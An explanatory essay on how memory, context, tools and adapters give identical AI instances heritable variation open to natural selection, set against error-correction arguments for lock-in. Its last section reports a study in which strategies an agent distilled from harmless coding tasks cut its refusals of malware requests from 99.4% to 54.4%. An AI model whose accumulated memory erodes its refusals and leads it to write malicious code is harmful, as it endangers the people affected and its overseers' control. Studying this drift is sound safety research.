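# Learning, memory and experience as sources of heritable variation among AI instances

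## What an AI instance consists of and what natural selection requires

A stored AI model is a file of weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone with access to the file can copy it exactly. An instance is a running copy of the model together with its instructions, its current task, usually some tools, and often notes from earlier work. Instances that start out identical can come to differ through what happens to them, and some of these differences may carry over when somebody makes further copies. Differences that carry over are heritable variation, which evolution by natural selection requires.

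Suppose a firm starts a thousand copies of one model file as bookkeepers, each for a different client. After a month, copy 412 has a folder with notes on how its client likes invoices laid out, a script it wrote to catch duplicate payments, and a reminder that the warehouse manager's figures run high. Copy 413, which works for a bakery, has none of these, though the two copies' weights are still identical. Are they still the same AI? Suppose also that 412 has done well and the firm wants fifty more bookkeepers. If an engineer starts them from the model file alone, they begin where 412 began a month ago. If the engineer also copies 412's folder, all fifty begin with its notes, its script and its reminder about the warehouse manager.

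The answer bears on a forecast by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). In *AGI and Lock-In*, they argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. They rely partly on error-correcting codes, which store data redundantly so that a computer can repair damaged bits. According to the paper, these codes would make errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years. The argument could easily be extended to predict that an AI system of countless copies would stay unified because no copy would ever come to want anything different from the rest, but this assumes that the copies do not vary in ways that matter.

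Shulman, one of the three, had earlier started from the opposite assumption in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which considers software emulations of human brains that people could copy cheaply and that would then diverge. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. So divergence need not end in conflict. But selection would sustain cooperation in such a population, so cooperation could break down for different reasons than in a population that never changes.

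### The parts of an instance

| Part | What it is | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stored numbers fixed by training | Every copy, identically |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before anything else | Usually all copies in one product, though customers may add their own |
| Context | The text and other input the model is working from at the moment | One instance |
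| Cached internal state | Intermediate results the model has computed from its context and keeps to save time | One instance |
| Long-term memory | Stored information that an instance writes in one session and reads in later ones | One instance, or a group with a common store |
| Tools and workspace | Programs the instance can call, and the files it works on | Tools mostly common, files often private |
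| Adapters | A small set of extra weights, trained separately and added to the base model | No instance, one instance, or all those serving one customer |

Some of these matter more than others for inheritance. The context disappears when a session ends unless something saves it. The cached state adds almost no information, since a computer with the weights and the context can rebuild it, apart from small rounding differences. Long-term memory and the workspace persist after the session, and they hold most of what 412 has accumulated over the month.

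A little notation makes the division clearer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write an agent's choice of action at step $t$ as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $Q$ is the task, and $m_t$ is whatever the agent has retrieved from its memory. The function $\pi$, the policy, is the rule that leads from these inputs to an action, and the weights do most of the work in it. The memory store itself, $M_t$, changes as the agent works. A first operation turns fresh material such as tool outputs, partial plans and feedback into candidate memories. A second merges them with what is already there, settles conflicts and throws out what seems useless. (The survey's name for this second operation is "evolution", which has nothing to do with natural selection.) Retrieval then draws $m_t$ from the store when the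 agent needs it.

Copying the weights copies the core of $\pi$, but not $M_t$ unless someone copies that too. Instances 412 and 413 have the same $\pi$, but they may treat the same doubtful invoice differently because their $m_t$ differs.

A fixed policy and a changing memory are not always this separate. Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, which consists of text and other discrete pieces, from latent memory, which is held in the model's internal states, and parametric memory, which is held in weights. An instance whose experience has been stored in an adapter has parametric memory, so its policy has changed somewhat and its weights are no longer identical to those of other instances, even though they share the same base model.

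### What "the same AI" can mean

People use the phrase for several different things, and whether the thousand bookkeepers count as one AI or many depends on which is meant. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six candidates: the weights, a character or persona, a single conversation, the model together with its prompts, tools and memory (a "scaffolded system"), a lineage of successive models, and all the running instances of one set of weights together. Bookkeepers 412 and 413 are the same AI if we go by weights, but two different ones if we go by scaffolded systems. If we go by character, they are probably still one, though a month of notes might change the manner of either. If we go by lineage, next year's model is also the same AI, even though every weight will have changed.

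A single conversation can also run on more than one set of weights, because a provider can switch it to another model partway through. Philosophers have asked which of the things called an instance survives such a switch, a move to new hardware, or an edit to the weights. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on how users recognise an AI's character, remarks that an average user who feels able to recognise Anthropic's model Claude by its behaviour may never have settled any of these questions.

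Natural selection depends on offspring resembling their parents, and a copy can closely resemble its original whether or not the two are strictly the same thing. Applying natural selection to AI does, however, require deciding what counts as an individual. For acquired differences, the natural choice is the instance, because the instance acquires them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Lewontin (1970), who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals in a population differ. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations, so prolific parents tend to have prolific offspring. The population evolves while all three principles hold.

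Natural selection requires variation among the members of a population, such as some wolves having longer legs than others. A population can multiply without variation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, Boudry and Friederich mention that most computer viruses copy themselves with no source of mutation. Such a virus spreads, but selection can't act on its copies because they don't differ.

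Differential reproduction means that variants leave different numbers of descendants. For example, long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more pups. The variants don't have to compete for resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still takes up a growing share of the population. Which variant is fitter, if either is, depends on the environment. Lewontin describes laboratory experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube. With an inhibiting chemical present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If both kept doubling at these rates for an hour, the mutant would gain on the original by a factor of about forty thousand. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

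Whether natural selection can act on AI instances depends on heredity. The pups of long-legged wolves tend to have long legs. A wolf lamed by a trap differs from its neighbours and raises fewer pups, but its pups walk normally, so selection does not make lameness rarer or more common. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of heredity open, so it could be genes, culture or even a folder of notes, provided that traits are correlated between parent and offspring.

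The conditions have a gap that matters here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, the philosopher Samir Okasha noticed that a trait can go with having more offspring, and can also go from parent to offspring on average, without the population responding to selection. Take four wolves. One long-legged wolf has four pups, all short-legged. The other long-legged wolf has a single pup, with long legs. Two short-legged wolves have two short-legged pups each. Long-legged parents average more pups (2.5 against 2), and only long-legged parents have long-legged young, yet long legs drop from half the parents to one pup in nine. Okasha's remedy is to require a positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent has and the average character of those offspring:

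$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z'_i) > 0$$

with $w_i$ for parent $i$'s number of offspring and $z'_i$ for their average character. For AI this means that it is not enough for successful instances to get copied often and for some instances to pass on what they have acquired. They have to be the same instances. A firm that makes fifty copies of its best bookkeeper from the clean model file, and copies notes along with the weights only for a few odd jobs, has both ingredients and no selection for good notes.

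In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a paper on how humans and AI might come to form joint evolutionary units, the evolutionary biologist Rainey describes present AI systems as cases of "persistence without descent" because they change cumulatively as developers retrain and update them, but do not reproduce. This fairly describes a model seen as one long-lived piece of infrastructure, but it fits individual instances less well, since a firm starts and stops them by the thousand and may use one as the starting point for others.

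### Replicators, genotypes and phenotypes

Richard Dawkins used "replicator" as a broader term than "gene" for whatever natural selection preserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) reports that he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Replicators have longevity (as a line of copies, since no single molecule lasts long), fecundity and copy-fidelity. A vehicle deals with the environment on the replicators' behalf, as an animal does for its genes.

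Dawkins denied that organisms are themselves replicators, because sex breaks them up and reassembles them every generation and because they cannot pass on changes in their structure. The second reason suggests a test, which is to alter something, copy it, and check whether the copy has the alteration. A model file passes, because every later copy of an altered file has the alteration. A line in 412's notes passes if somebody copies the notes. Whether the instance as a whole passes depends on how much of it is copied. Some philosophers think Dawkins required too much. Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution needs only similarity across generations, not strict copying. By that standard, a summary of 412's notes would qualify, as would a duplicate.

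The other pair of terms separates what an organism inherits from how it turns out. Its genotype is its set of hereditary constituents, and its phenotype is its set of characteristics, such as size, shape and way of moving. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) traces both words to the Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen, who introduced them in 1909 after experiments with beans. His plants mostly fertilised themselves, which gave him pure lines, each with a single genotype or close to it. Beans within a pure line still varied in length, but their average length stayed the same from one generation to the next. Sowing only the longest beans of a pure line did not raise the average, because the extra length of those beans had come from soil, position in the pod and luck.

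A thousand copies of one model file resemble a pure line. They vary, but if they pass on only their weights, copying the best one gives the same result as copying any other.

The comparison depends on that "if", and biologists no longer agree that DNA is the only hereditary material. Some proposals that Dietrich and DiMarco discuss would also count chemical marks on the DNA, modified proteins or cell membranes, as long as some copying process carries their structure into the next generation. By that broader standard, 412's folder is part of its phenotype while the engineer copies only the weights, and becomes part of its genotype once the engineer starts copying the folder too.

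### Germ line and body

In most familiar animals, something prevents parents from passing on the changes their bodies undergo during life. Egg and sperm cells, with the cells they come from, form the germ line, and everything else is body, or soma. August Weismann argued in the 1880s and 1890s that only the germ line carries the complete hereditary substance, that body cells receive portions of it, and that nothing that happens to body cells can affect the germ line. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the muscle he builds at work. Bline, Le Goff and Allard (2020), in *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?*, point out that other scientists almost universally rejected Weismann's detailed theory but kept its conclusion, which later textbooks redrew as a one-way path from germ cells to body. This picture is called the Weismann barrier. The barrier acts as a filter in evolution,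 because each generation starts again from the germ line, without the changes its parents' bodies went through.

Some effects of a parent's experience cross the barrier. In mice, diet and stress change the small RNA molecules in sperm, and Bline and colleagues cite experiments in which injecting fertilised eggs with RNA fragments from the sperm of males on a high-fat diet was enough to cause metabolic problems in the offspring. Many organisms have no such barrier. Plants, sponges and corals do not set a germ line apart in the embryo. For *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* (2023), López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues broke branches off three coral colonies just before spawning and compared each branch's DNA with that of its own sperm. About 26% of the mutations that had arisen in a branch since the embryo were also in the sperm, whereas Weismann's theory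 predicts none. The researchers concluded that stem cells produce both body tissue and sperm throughout the colony's life, so a mutation in a stem cell reaches both. The coral's finished tissue was therefore probably not the source of the mutations in the sperm.

Whether AI has anything like a germ line depends on how people make the copies. When every new instance starts from one master file that no instance can write to, the file corresponds to the germ line, and the context, notes and workspace correspond to the body. Nothing that instance 412 learned then passes to later instances. But this separation is a working practice, and an engineer can end it by copying one more folder, whereas a mammal has no way to end its own. Copying a whole instance, including its notes, is closer to how Weismann imagined reproduction in the earliest single-celled organisms. He thought their hereditary particles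 were scattered through the cell, so a change to them anywhere could pass on at the next division.

Retraining provides another route to inheritance. Rainey observes that current systems gather information from their users and that developers keep the resulting improvements when they retrain. He likens this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits that a parent acquired during its lifetime. Use then changes the master file itself, and every instance started from the new file has the change from the beginning.

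## The argument that exact copying prevents evolution

A firm that keeps copying its master file might introduce a few errors each time. Copies of copies would collect more errors, and eventually one of them might lead people to copy that version more often than the others. The file would then be evolving, much as bacteria do. A well-known argument concludes that this need not happen:

1. Natural selection needs heritable variation.
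2. In a digital replicator, heritable variation comes from copying errors.
3. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors negligible.
4. So there is nothing for selection to act on, and the replicators don't evolve.

Lewontin's conditions require heritable variation, and hardly anyone disputes this. The claim about codes rests on mathematics and engineering, and it is mostly correct. Premise 2, that heritable variation comes from copying errors, is the disputed one. For example, new instances can inherit bookkeeper 412's notes, which did not come from a copying error.

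### Self-replicating machines and space probes

People first made this argument about machines that build copies of themselves. Around 2000, nanotechnology researchers worried that microscopic machines of this kind might multiply out of control and evolve. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* recommended that a device carrying its own building instructions should encrypt them, so that any copying error would randomise the blueprint and produce junk. In a living thing, a copying error might produce a slightly different organism. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, made the inability to evolve a design requirement. They distinguish "units of evolution", which multiply, breed true and vary, from replicators that never vary, which are only "units of selection".

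The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument more quantitative in a 2007 essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering a prediction that natural selection will continue as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that the prediction leaves out how much selection there would be. He used the Price equation, which relates the change in a population's average trait to the covariance between that trait and reproductive success.

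Corporations compete, fail and occasionally spin off new companies, but Yudkowsky thought they passed on their traits poorly. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, whatever selection achieved more than four generations ago has been lost. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage has time to spread through a population over 768 generations.

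Nanodevices with encrypted instructions have nearly perfect heredity but hardly vary, so there are almost no differences between them that could covary with reproduction. Manufacturing errors don't add heritable variation, because a faulty device still passes the original instructions to its offspring.

Yudkowsky also argued that such devices would run out of generations. If a device and all its descendants copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, they would outnumber the atoms in the Earth after about 170 doublings, or two days. Growth would have to stop before then, and selection could continue only if new devices kept replacing old ones. This part of the argument applies poorly to AI instances, since firms stop old ones and start new ones all the time.

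Yudkowsky meant his conditions for complex adaptations, which take many rounds of selection to build. One commenter on the essay objected that a single round could do harm. If a device lost the circuit that stops it from replicating, its descendants would multiply exponentially without any further mutation. Exact copying answers this objection if it is exact enough to prevent even one such error.

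*AGI and Lock-In* points to a similar argument that Shulman made in 2012 about space colonisation. He considered a civilisation that sends out self-copying probes with orders to settle distant galaxies first and create happy lives there afterwards. Shulman thought evolution would not turn them into probes that only colonise. The extra orders would take up perhaps a billionth of a probe's data storage and slow its travel by about a trillionth, and random variation, such as uneven distances between stars, would far outweigh this handicap. The orders would also be unlikely to mutate, because computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which would make a substantive mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in living things.

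*AGI and Lock-In* also considers whether something like a computer virus could evolve by accident in a society of AI systems. Diseases evolve because DNA and RNA are sometimes copied incorrectly. The paper predicts that error correction will make the chance of comparable low-level errors in AI systems effectively zero, but allows that different contexts and histories would still cause some variation.

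### How error correction works

The simplest code is repetition. A computer stores several copies of the data and, for each bit (a single 0 or 1), takes whatever value most of the copies have. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them have an error in the same place. If each bit has a small probability $p$ of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent, the chance of this is about $3p^2$, because there are three possible pairs. With five copies, three must be wrong together, and there are ten ways to choose three out of five, so the chance is about $10p^3$. In general, for $2k+1$ copies,

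$$P(\text{wrong vote}) \approx \binom{2k+1}{k+1}\,p^{\,k+1}$$

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Suppose one bit in a million is wrong in each copy.

| Copies in the vote | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Expected wrong bits in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | 16 million |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ | 48 |
| 5 | $10^{-17}$ | 0.00016 |
| 7 | $3.5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.00000000056 |

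With five copies, the firm could repeat the whole process about 6,000 times before it should expect a single wrong bit.

For long-term storage, the computer also has to repair the copies regularly. If one bit in a million flips each year, and the computer takes a majority vote on each bit and corrects all the copies every year, five copies should last about 6,000 years before the first wrong bit, and seven about 1.8 billion years. Without repairs, about 43% of the bits in each copy will be wrong after a million years, and a vote among a handful of copies will recover very little.

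Repetition wastes space, since five copies of the file take up ten terabytes. Better codes add check bits, each of which depends on several bits of the data. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, one or more checks fail, and the pattern of failures shows which bit it was. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, just enough to distinguish an error in each of the seven positions from no error at all.

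Other codes handle errors that come in bursts. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on keeping a self-replicating lunar machine from evolving, Ellery and Eiben review the codes that spacecraft use. One is a Reed-Solomon code that adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can repair up to 16 bad symbols per block. A symbol is a group of bits, so several neighbouring flips within one symbol count as one error.

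How little redundancy would be enough? Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem gives the limit. If each bit flips independently with probability $p$, the share of the stored bits that can carry data is at most

$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At any share below $C$, some code can make the chance of error as small as desired if the blocks of data are long enough. When $p$ is one in a million, $H(p)$ is about 0.00002, so in principle the two-terabyte file needs only about 43 megabytes of redundancy. The theorem doesn't show how to construct such a code, but *AGI and Lock-In* notes that the best modern codes come close to the limit.

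Computers can also make mistakes while working with data, so protecting the stored file is not enough. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build reliable computations from unreliable parts. The computer splits the work into small steps, performs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common answer on to the next step. The chance of a wrong answer at any step falls exponentially as hardware is added. A computation with $w$ steps needs an error rate of around $1/w$ per step, so the hardware needed for each step grows in proportion to $\log w$. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it. The total work grows as $w \log w$, compared with $w$ for the unprotected computation.

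Hashes detect errors with little computation, but don't correct them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string. The chance that a random change leaves a 256-bit hash unaltered is about one in $10^{77}$. Before starting an instance, software can compute the hash of its weights, compare it with the correct value, and run the file only if the two match. If they don't, the operator fetches a good copy from elsewhere. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar safeguard for robots, in which a failed checksum halts construction or makes the machine destroy itself.

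### How reliable the hardware is

These methods assume that the data are discrete, because a voltage that has drifted from 0.5 to 0.5001 may have no correct value to return to, as a bit that should be 1 does. This assumption is safe for current AI, nearly all of which runs on digital numbers. It would fail for Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine, whose analogue neural networks are built from vacuum tubes. Its circuits might need individual tuning to compensate for manufacturing differences.

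The assumption that errors are independent is less safe. Suppose that the same one bit in a trillion flips in every copy, perhaps because one faulty chip wrote them all. A vote among five copies would then leave about 16 wrong bits in the file, and so would a vote among fifty. A fire in a building that holds every copy is a more extreme case. The remedy is to keep copies in different places, on different hardware, and to check them against a hash made before the copying.

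Measurements of stored data suggest that one wrong bit in a million is a pessimistic estimate, but also that errors cluster. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one part in a billion. If the 500 errors the study detected account for all the damage, each destroyed about 256 kilobytes on average, which suggests that the bits did not fail independently. The paper also cites a study that followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The drives' controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only a routine scan found them.

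Processors are now a greater concern than disks. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without a crash or warning. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres do this because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip. The same chips keep making errors. Among defective AI accelerators that Mitra and colleagues monitored during training, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

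The errors also differ from the isolated bit flips that simple models assume. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. About half of the corrupted values became zeros. Of the remaining ordinary errors, fewer than 40% changed only a single bit, and the wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory. Only about 1% were infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily spot. The GPU's memory had error correction, but much of its logic did not. According to the paper, detecting such logic errors usually takes twice the computation and correcting them takes three times, much as in von Neumann's scheme.

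None of this much weakens the case that stored weights can be copied exactly. A defective chip may corrupt a copy, but the corrupted copy is very unlikely to have the right hash. If the chip makes an error while running an instance, the instance may give a wrong answer, but the master file is unaffected. Unless someone saves that answer and passes it on, it is not inherited, just as a wolf lamed by a trap does not pass its lameness to its pups.

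Errors during training are harder to catch, because nobody has a correct file to compare with. Each training step builds on the weights from the step before, so a wrong number can affect everything after it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its model of that name, describes a training run in which engineers repeated about 0.25% of steps because they suspected silent corruption. Of these repeats, 6% turned out to involve real hardware errors, or about one in 6,700 of all steps.

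Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied the effects of undetected errors by deliberately corrupting the training of two small language models. Some faults caused a large jump in prediction error that soon faded. Faults in the calculations that determine which parts of the text the model attends to had little immediate effect but the largest lasting one. Error correction applied after training would preserve such damage along with everything else in the file. But every copy of the file would have the same damage, so it would not create differences among the copies for selection to act on.

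If a few errors did get through when the weights were copied, many would break the model. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes tests that flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of neural networks, including two of Meta's Llama language models. Flips in exponent bits, which set the scale of a number, caused catastrophic failures at rates as low as one in a trillion. Flips in the other bits had no significant effect until the rate reached one in 100,000. In the two-terabyte example, about half of the 16 million wrong bits would be exponent bits if the weights were in the same number format as in the tests, so an unprotected copy would almost certainly be useless. A copy with a handful of flips in the other bits would work, and later copies would inherit the flips, but these would make little difference to the model's behaviour, so selection would have little to favour even without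 error correction.

### Inheritance with an unchanged blueprint

The people who wanted to stop machines from evolving saw early on that copying the blueprint perfectly might not be enough. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix about "physical mutation". If a robot arm is built slightly wrong, and the fault makes it build other arms with the same fault, the defect passes from machine to machine even though the blueprint has not changed.

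They quote Yudkowsky, who raised the same possibility and compared it to prion diseases. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way, so the misfolding spreads without any DNA mutation. In his example, a lever arm with a manufacturing defect still works, but every lever arm made with its help has the same defect. Machines would then inherit information that was never in their instructions. Error-correcting codes applied to the instructions would not detect the defect, because the instructions would be correct.

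Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2007 essay and argued that selection could act only very weakly on prions of this kind. If a defect let a device use one carbon atom fewer and so cut its copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, the improved devices would need about 100 million generations, or more than 3,000 years of uninterrupted doubling, to double in number relative to the others. They would run out of material long before that.

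His reply depends on such defects being rare and having tiny effects. That is plausible for a lever arm, which has few ways to be wrong and still work, but much less plausible for an AI instance's notes and scripts, which exist because they change how the instance works. Bookkeeper 412's script for catching duplicate payments may be why the firm wants more instances like 412. Copying the script resembles Yudkowsky's prion case, except that the inherited difference is larger and someone passed it on deliberately.

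Some of the same literature treats learning as a separate danger. Freitas and Merkle list the ability to learn from the environment among the features that make a replicator evolvable, and they warn that safety falls as machines become able to pass more versatile memories to their offspring. Ellery and Eiben use error correction to prevent their lunar machines from evolving. They also fix the weights of the machines' neural networks so that the machines cannot learn while in use, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if copying errors were the only source of change they feared.

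Keeping the weights fixed would not be enough to prevent evolution among today's AI instances, because they can write notes and read them later. More accurate copying would not help either, because error-correcting codes protect notes as well as they protect weights. Yudkowsky counted high-fidelity heredity among the conditions for evolution to build complex adaptations, and a firm that makes exact copies of whole instances, notes included, meets that condition better than any animal does.

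## How instances with identical weights come to differ

Copies of a model can come to differ in other ways besides their notes. Two instances with no notes can give different answers within seconds of starting, because software picks each word partly at random. At the other extreme, a firm can retrain one copy until hardly any of its weights match the original's. The sizes below are rough and assume the same two-terabyte model as the error-correction example.

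| Source of difference | What physically changes | Rough size | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice and rounding | Which word comes next | A few bytes | One word, unless later text builds on it |
| Context | The text the model is working from | Up to a few megabytes | Until the session ends |
| Long-term memory | Files or database entries | Kilobytes to megabytes | Until something edits or deletes them |
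| Tools and workflows | Program code and instructions | Kilobytes to megabytes | Until something replaces them |
| Adapter | A separate file of extra weights | Megabytes to gigabytes | As long as the operator loads it |
| Full fine-tuning | The weights themselves | Up to two terabytes | Until someone restores the old file |

### Random choices and rounding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ it knows, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

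$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random. The operator sets the temperature $T$, and a low value makes the highest-scoring token almost certain to be drawn. Suppose that at every step one token has a 90% chance and another has 10%. Two instances with the same prompt then draw the same token at any given step with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and there is about a 2% chance that their first twenty tokens are all the same.

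An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the top token, but instances may still differ because computers round numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(1 + 10^{16}) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^{16} - 10^{16})$ gives 1. A chip that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The resulting differences are tiny and change which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost equal scores.

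Each randomly chosen token becomes part of the text that the model works from next, so a momentary choice can affect later work without changing the weights. A single random draw might have led Bookkeeper 412 to open the warehouse accounts first, find the inflated figures, and save its note about the manager.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

If an AI bookkeeper's context contains three invoices sorted by a client's private coding scheme, it will probably sort a fourth the same way, even though the scheme never appeared in its training. In this process, called in-context learning, the examples change the probabilities of the model's outputs without changing its weights.

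Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a context nevertheless has the same effect as a particular change to the weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from the context, and a small neural network then processes the result. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and $a + \delta$ its output with the context. The small network begins by multiplying this by a weight matrix $W$, so the context turns $Wa$ into $W(a+\delta)$. Now remove the context and add the following to $W$ instead:

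$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Since $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, the altered matrix gives $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$, exactly as before. Everything later in the block is therefore the same too.

This derivation leaves out some features of real transformers, but the result still holds with them included. Dherin and colleagues proved a fuller version for stacks of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer. The model's output with the context differed from its output with the altered weights by about one part in a million. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to the design of Google's Gemma models, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended it to any token in any block.

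The change, $\Delta W$, is a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, 20,000 numbers therefore determine the change to 100 million weights.

The stored file stays the same and no chip ever computes $\Delta W$, so the model is not retraining itself. $\Delta W$ also depends on the token that the model is processing, so in general no single fixed change to the weights can reproduce a context's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximated this effect, and it worked better on new queries as they fitted it to more examples, but they tested this only on a one-layer model doing linear regression. They also wrote the effect of successive tokens as a series of training steps. They note that any series of additive changes can take that form, so the form alone is little evidence of a resemblance to training.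 Their experiments give better evidence, because the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real training on the same examples.

The result means that even if an error-correcting code keeps $W$ identical in bookkeepers 412 and 413, each can behave as though it had a slightly different $W$, but only until its context ends.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, found that a page of text describing an agent's personality affected the length of its posts more than a change of developer did. They ran agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their personality files. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one with an explainer's personality averaged 261. When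 the researchers kept the default file and changed the model instead, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the files' influence, because the researchers wrote the personalities to be as distinct as possible. Each condition also had only one agent.

The models in that study could hold between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of context, or roughly a megabyte of text at most. When an agent's context filled up, the software compacted the older part into a summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that long-term memories serve much the same purpose, because in both cases the model writes compressed information for a later instance to use.

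### Long-term memory

An instance writes notes to its memory store, revises them and retrieves them in later sessions without changing its weights. A note affects behaviour only if a session retrieves it. Hu and colleagues describe some systems that search their memory once, at the start of a task, and others that search whenever the task calls for it. They also distinguish factual memory, such as the date a bakery pays its suppliers, from experiential memory, such as a method that worked last time.

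These steps have become more automatic in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, mostly saved things when a user asked it to. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which picks out memories from past chats. A third version, which began rolling out in June 2026, also revises old entries. For example, it changes an entry saying that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there. So an instance's memory can change even when nobody is using it.

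The process loses some information. In OpenAI's own tests, the new ChatGPT memory system recalled facts correctly 82.8% of the time, up from 67.9% in 2025, and stayed accurate as time passed 75.1% of the time, up from 52.2% (Neowin, *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*).

Anthropic offers a similar service to firms that build their own agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as ordinary files, which developers can export, share among agents, trace to the session that wrote them, and roll back to an earlier version. The online retailer Rakuten reports that its agents make 97% fewer first-pass errors with this memory.

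In May 2026 Anthropic added a dreaming process of its own, still a research preview. The process reviews the sessions of many agents, looks for recurring mistakes and for methods that several agents have settled on, and rewrites the memory store accordingly (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). A developer can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. This pooling can make instances more alike, since 412 and 413 will differ less if both read from a store that combines their notes than if each keeps its own.

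### How harmless experience weakens refusals

So far the notes have concerned how to do a job. Could they also change what an instance is willing to do? Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such effects in agents that improve themselves through use, and named the unwanted ones "misevolution". They describe an agent as four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps and the division of labour by which the agent gets through a task. In their notation,

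$$\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W}), \qquad \theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

where $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did on a task, $r$ is the feedback it got, and $f$ is the rule that updates one or more of the parts. Designers usually choose $f$ to improve performance on tasks. Whether the agent stays safe usually plays no part in the choice.

The researchers' main memory experiment used an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software-repair problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software, once without the strategies and once with them in its context, using the same weights both times. It refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The share of requests for which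 it produced successful malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

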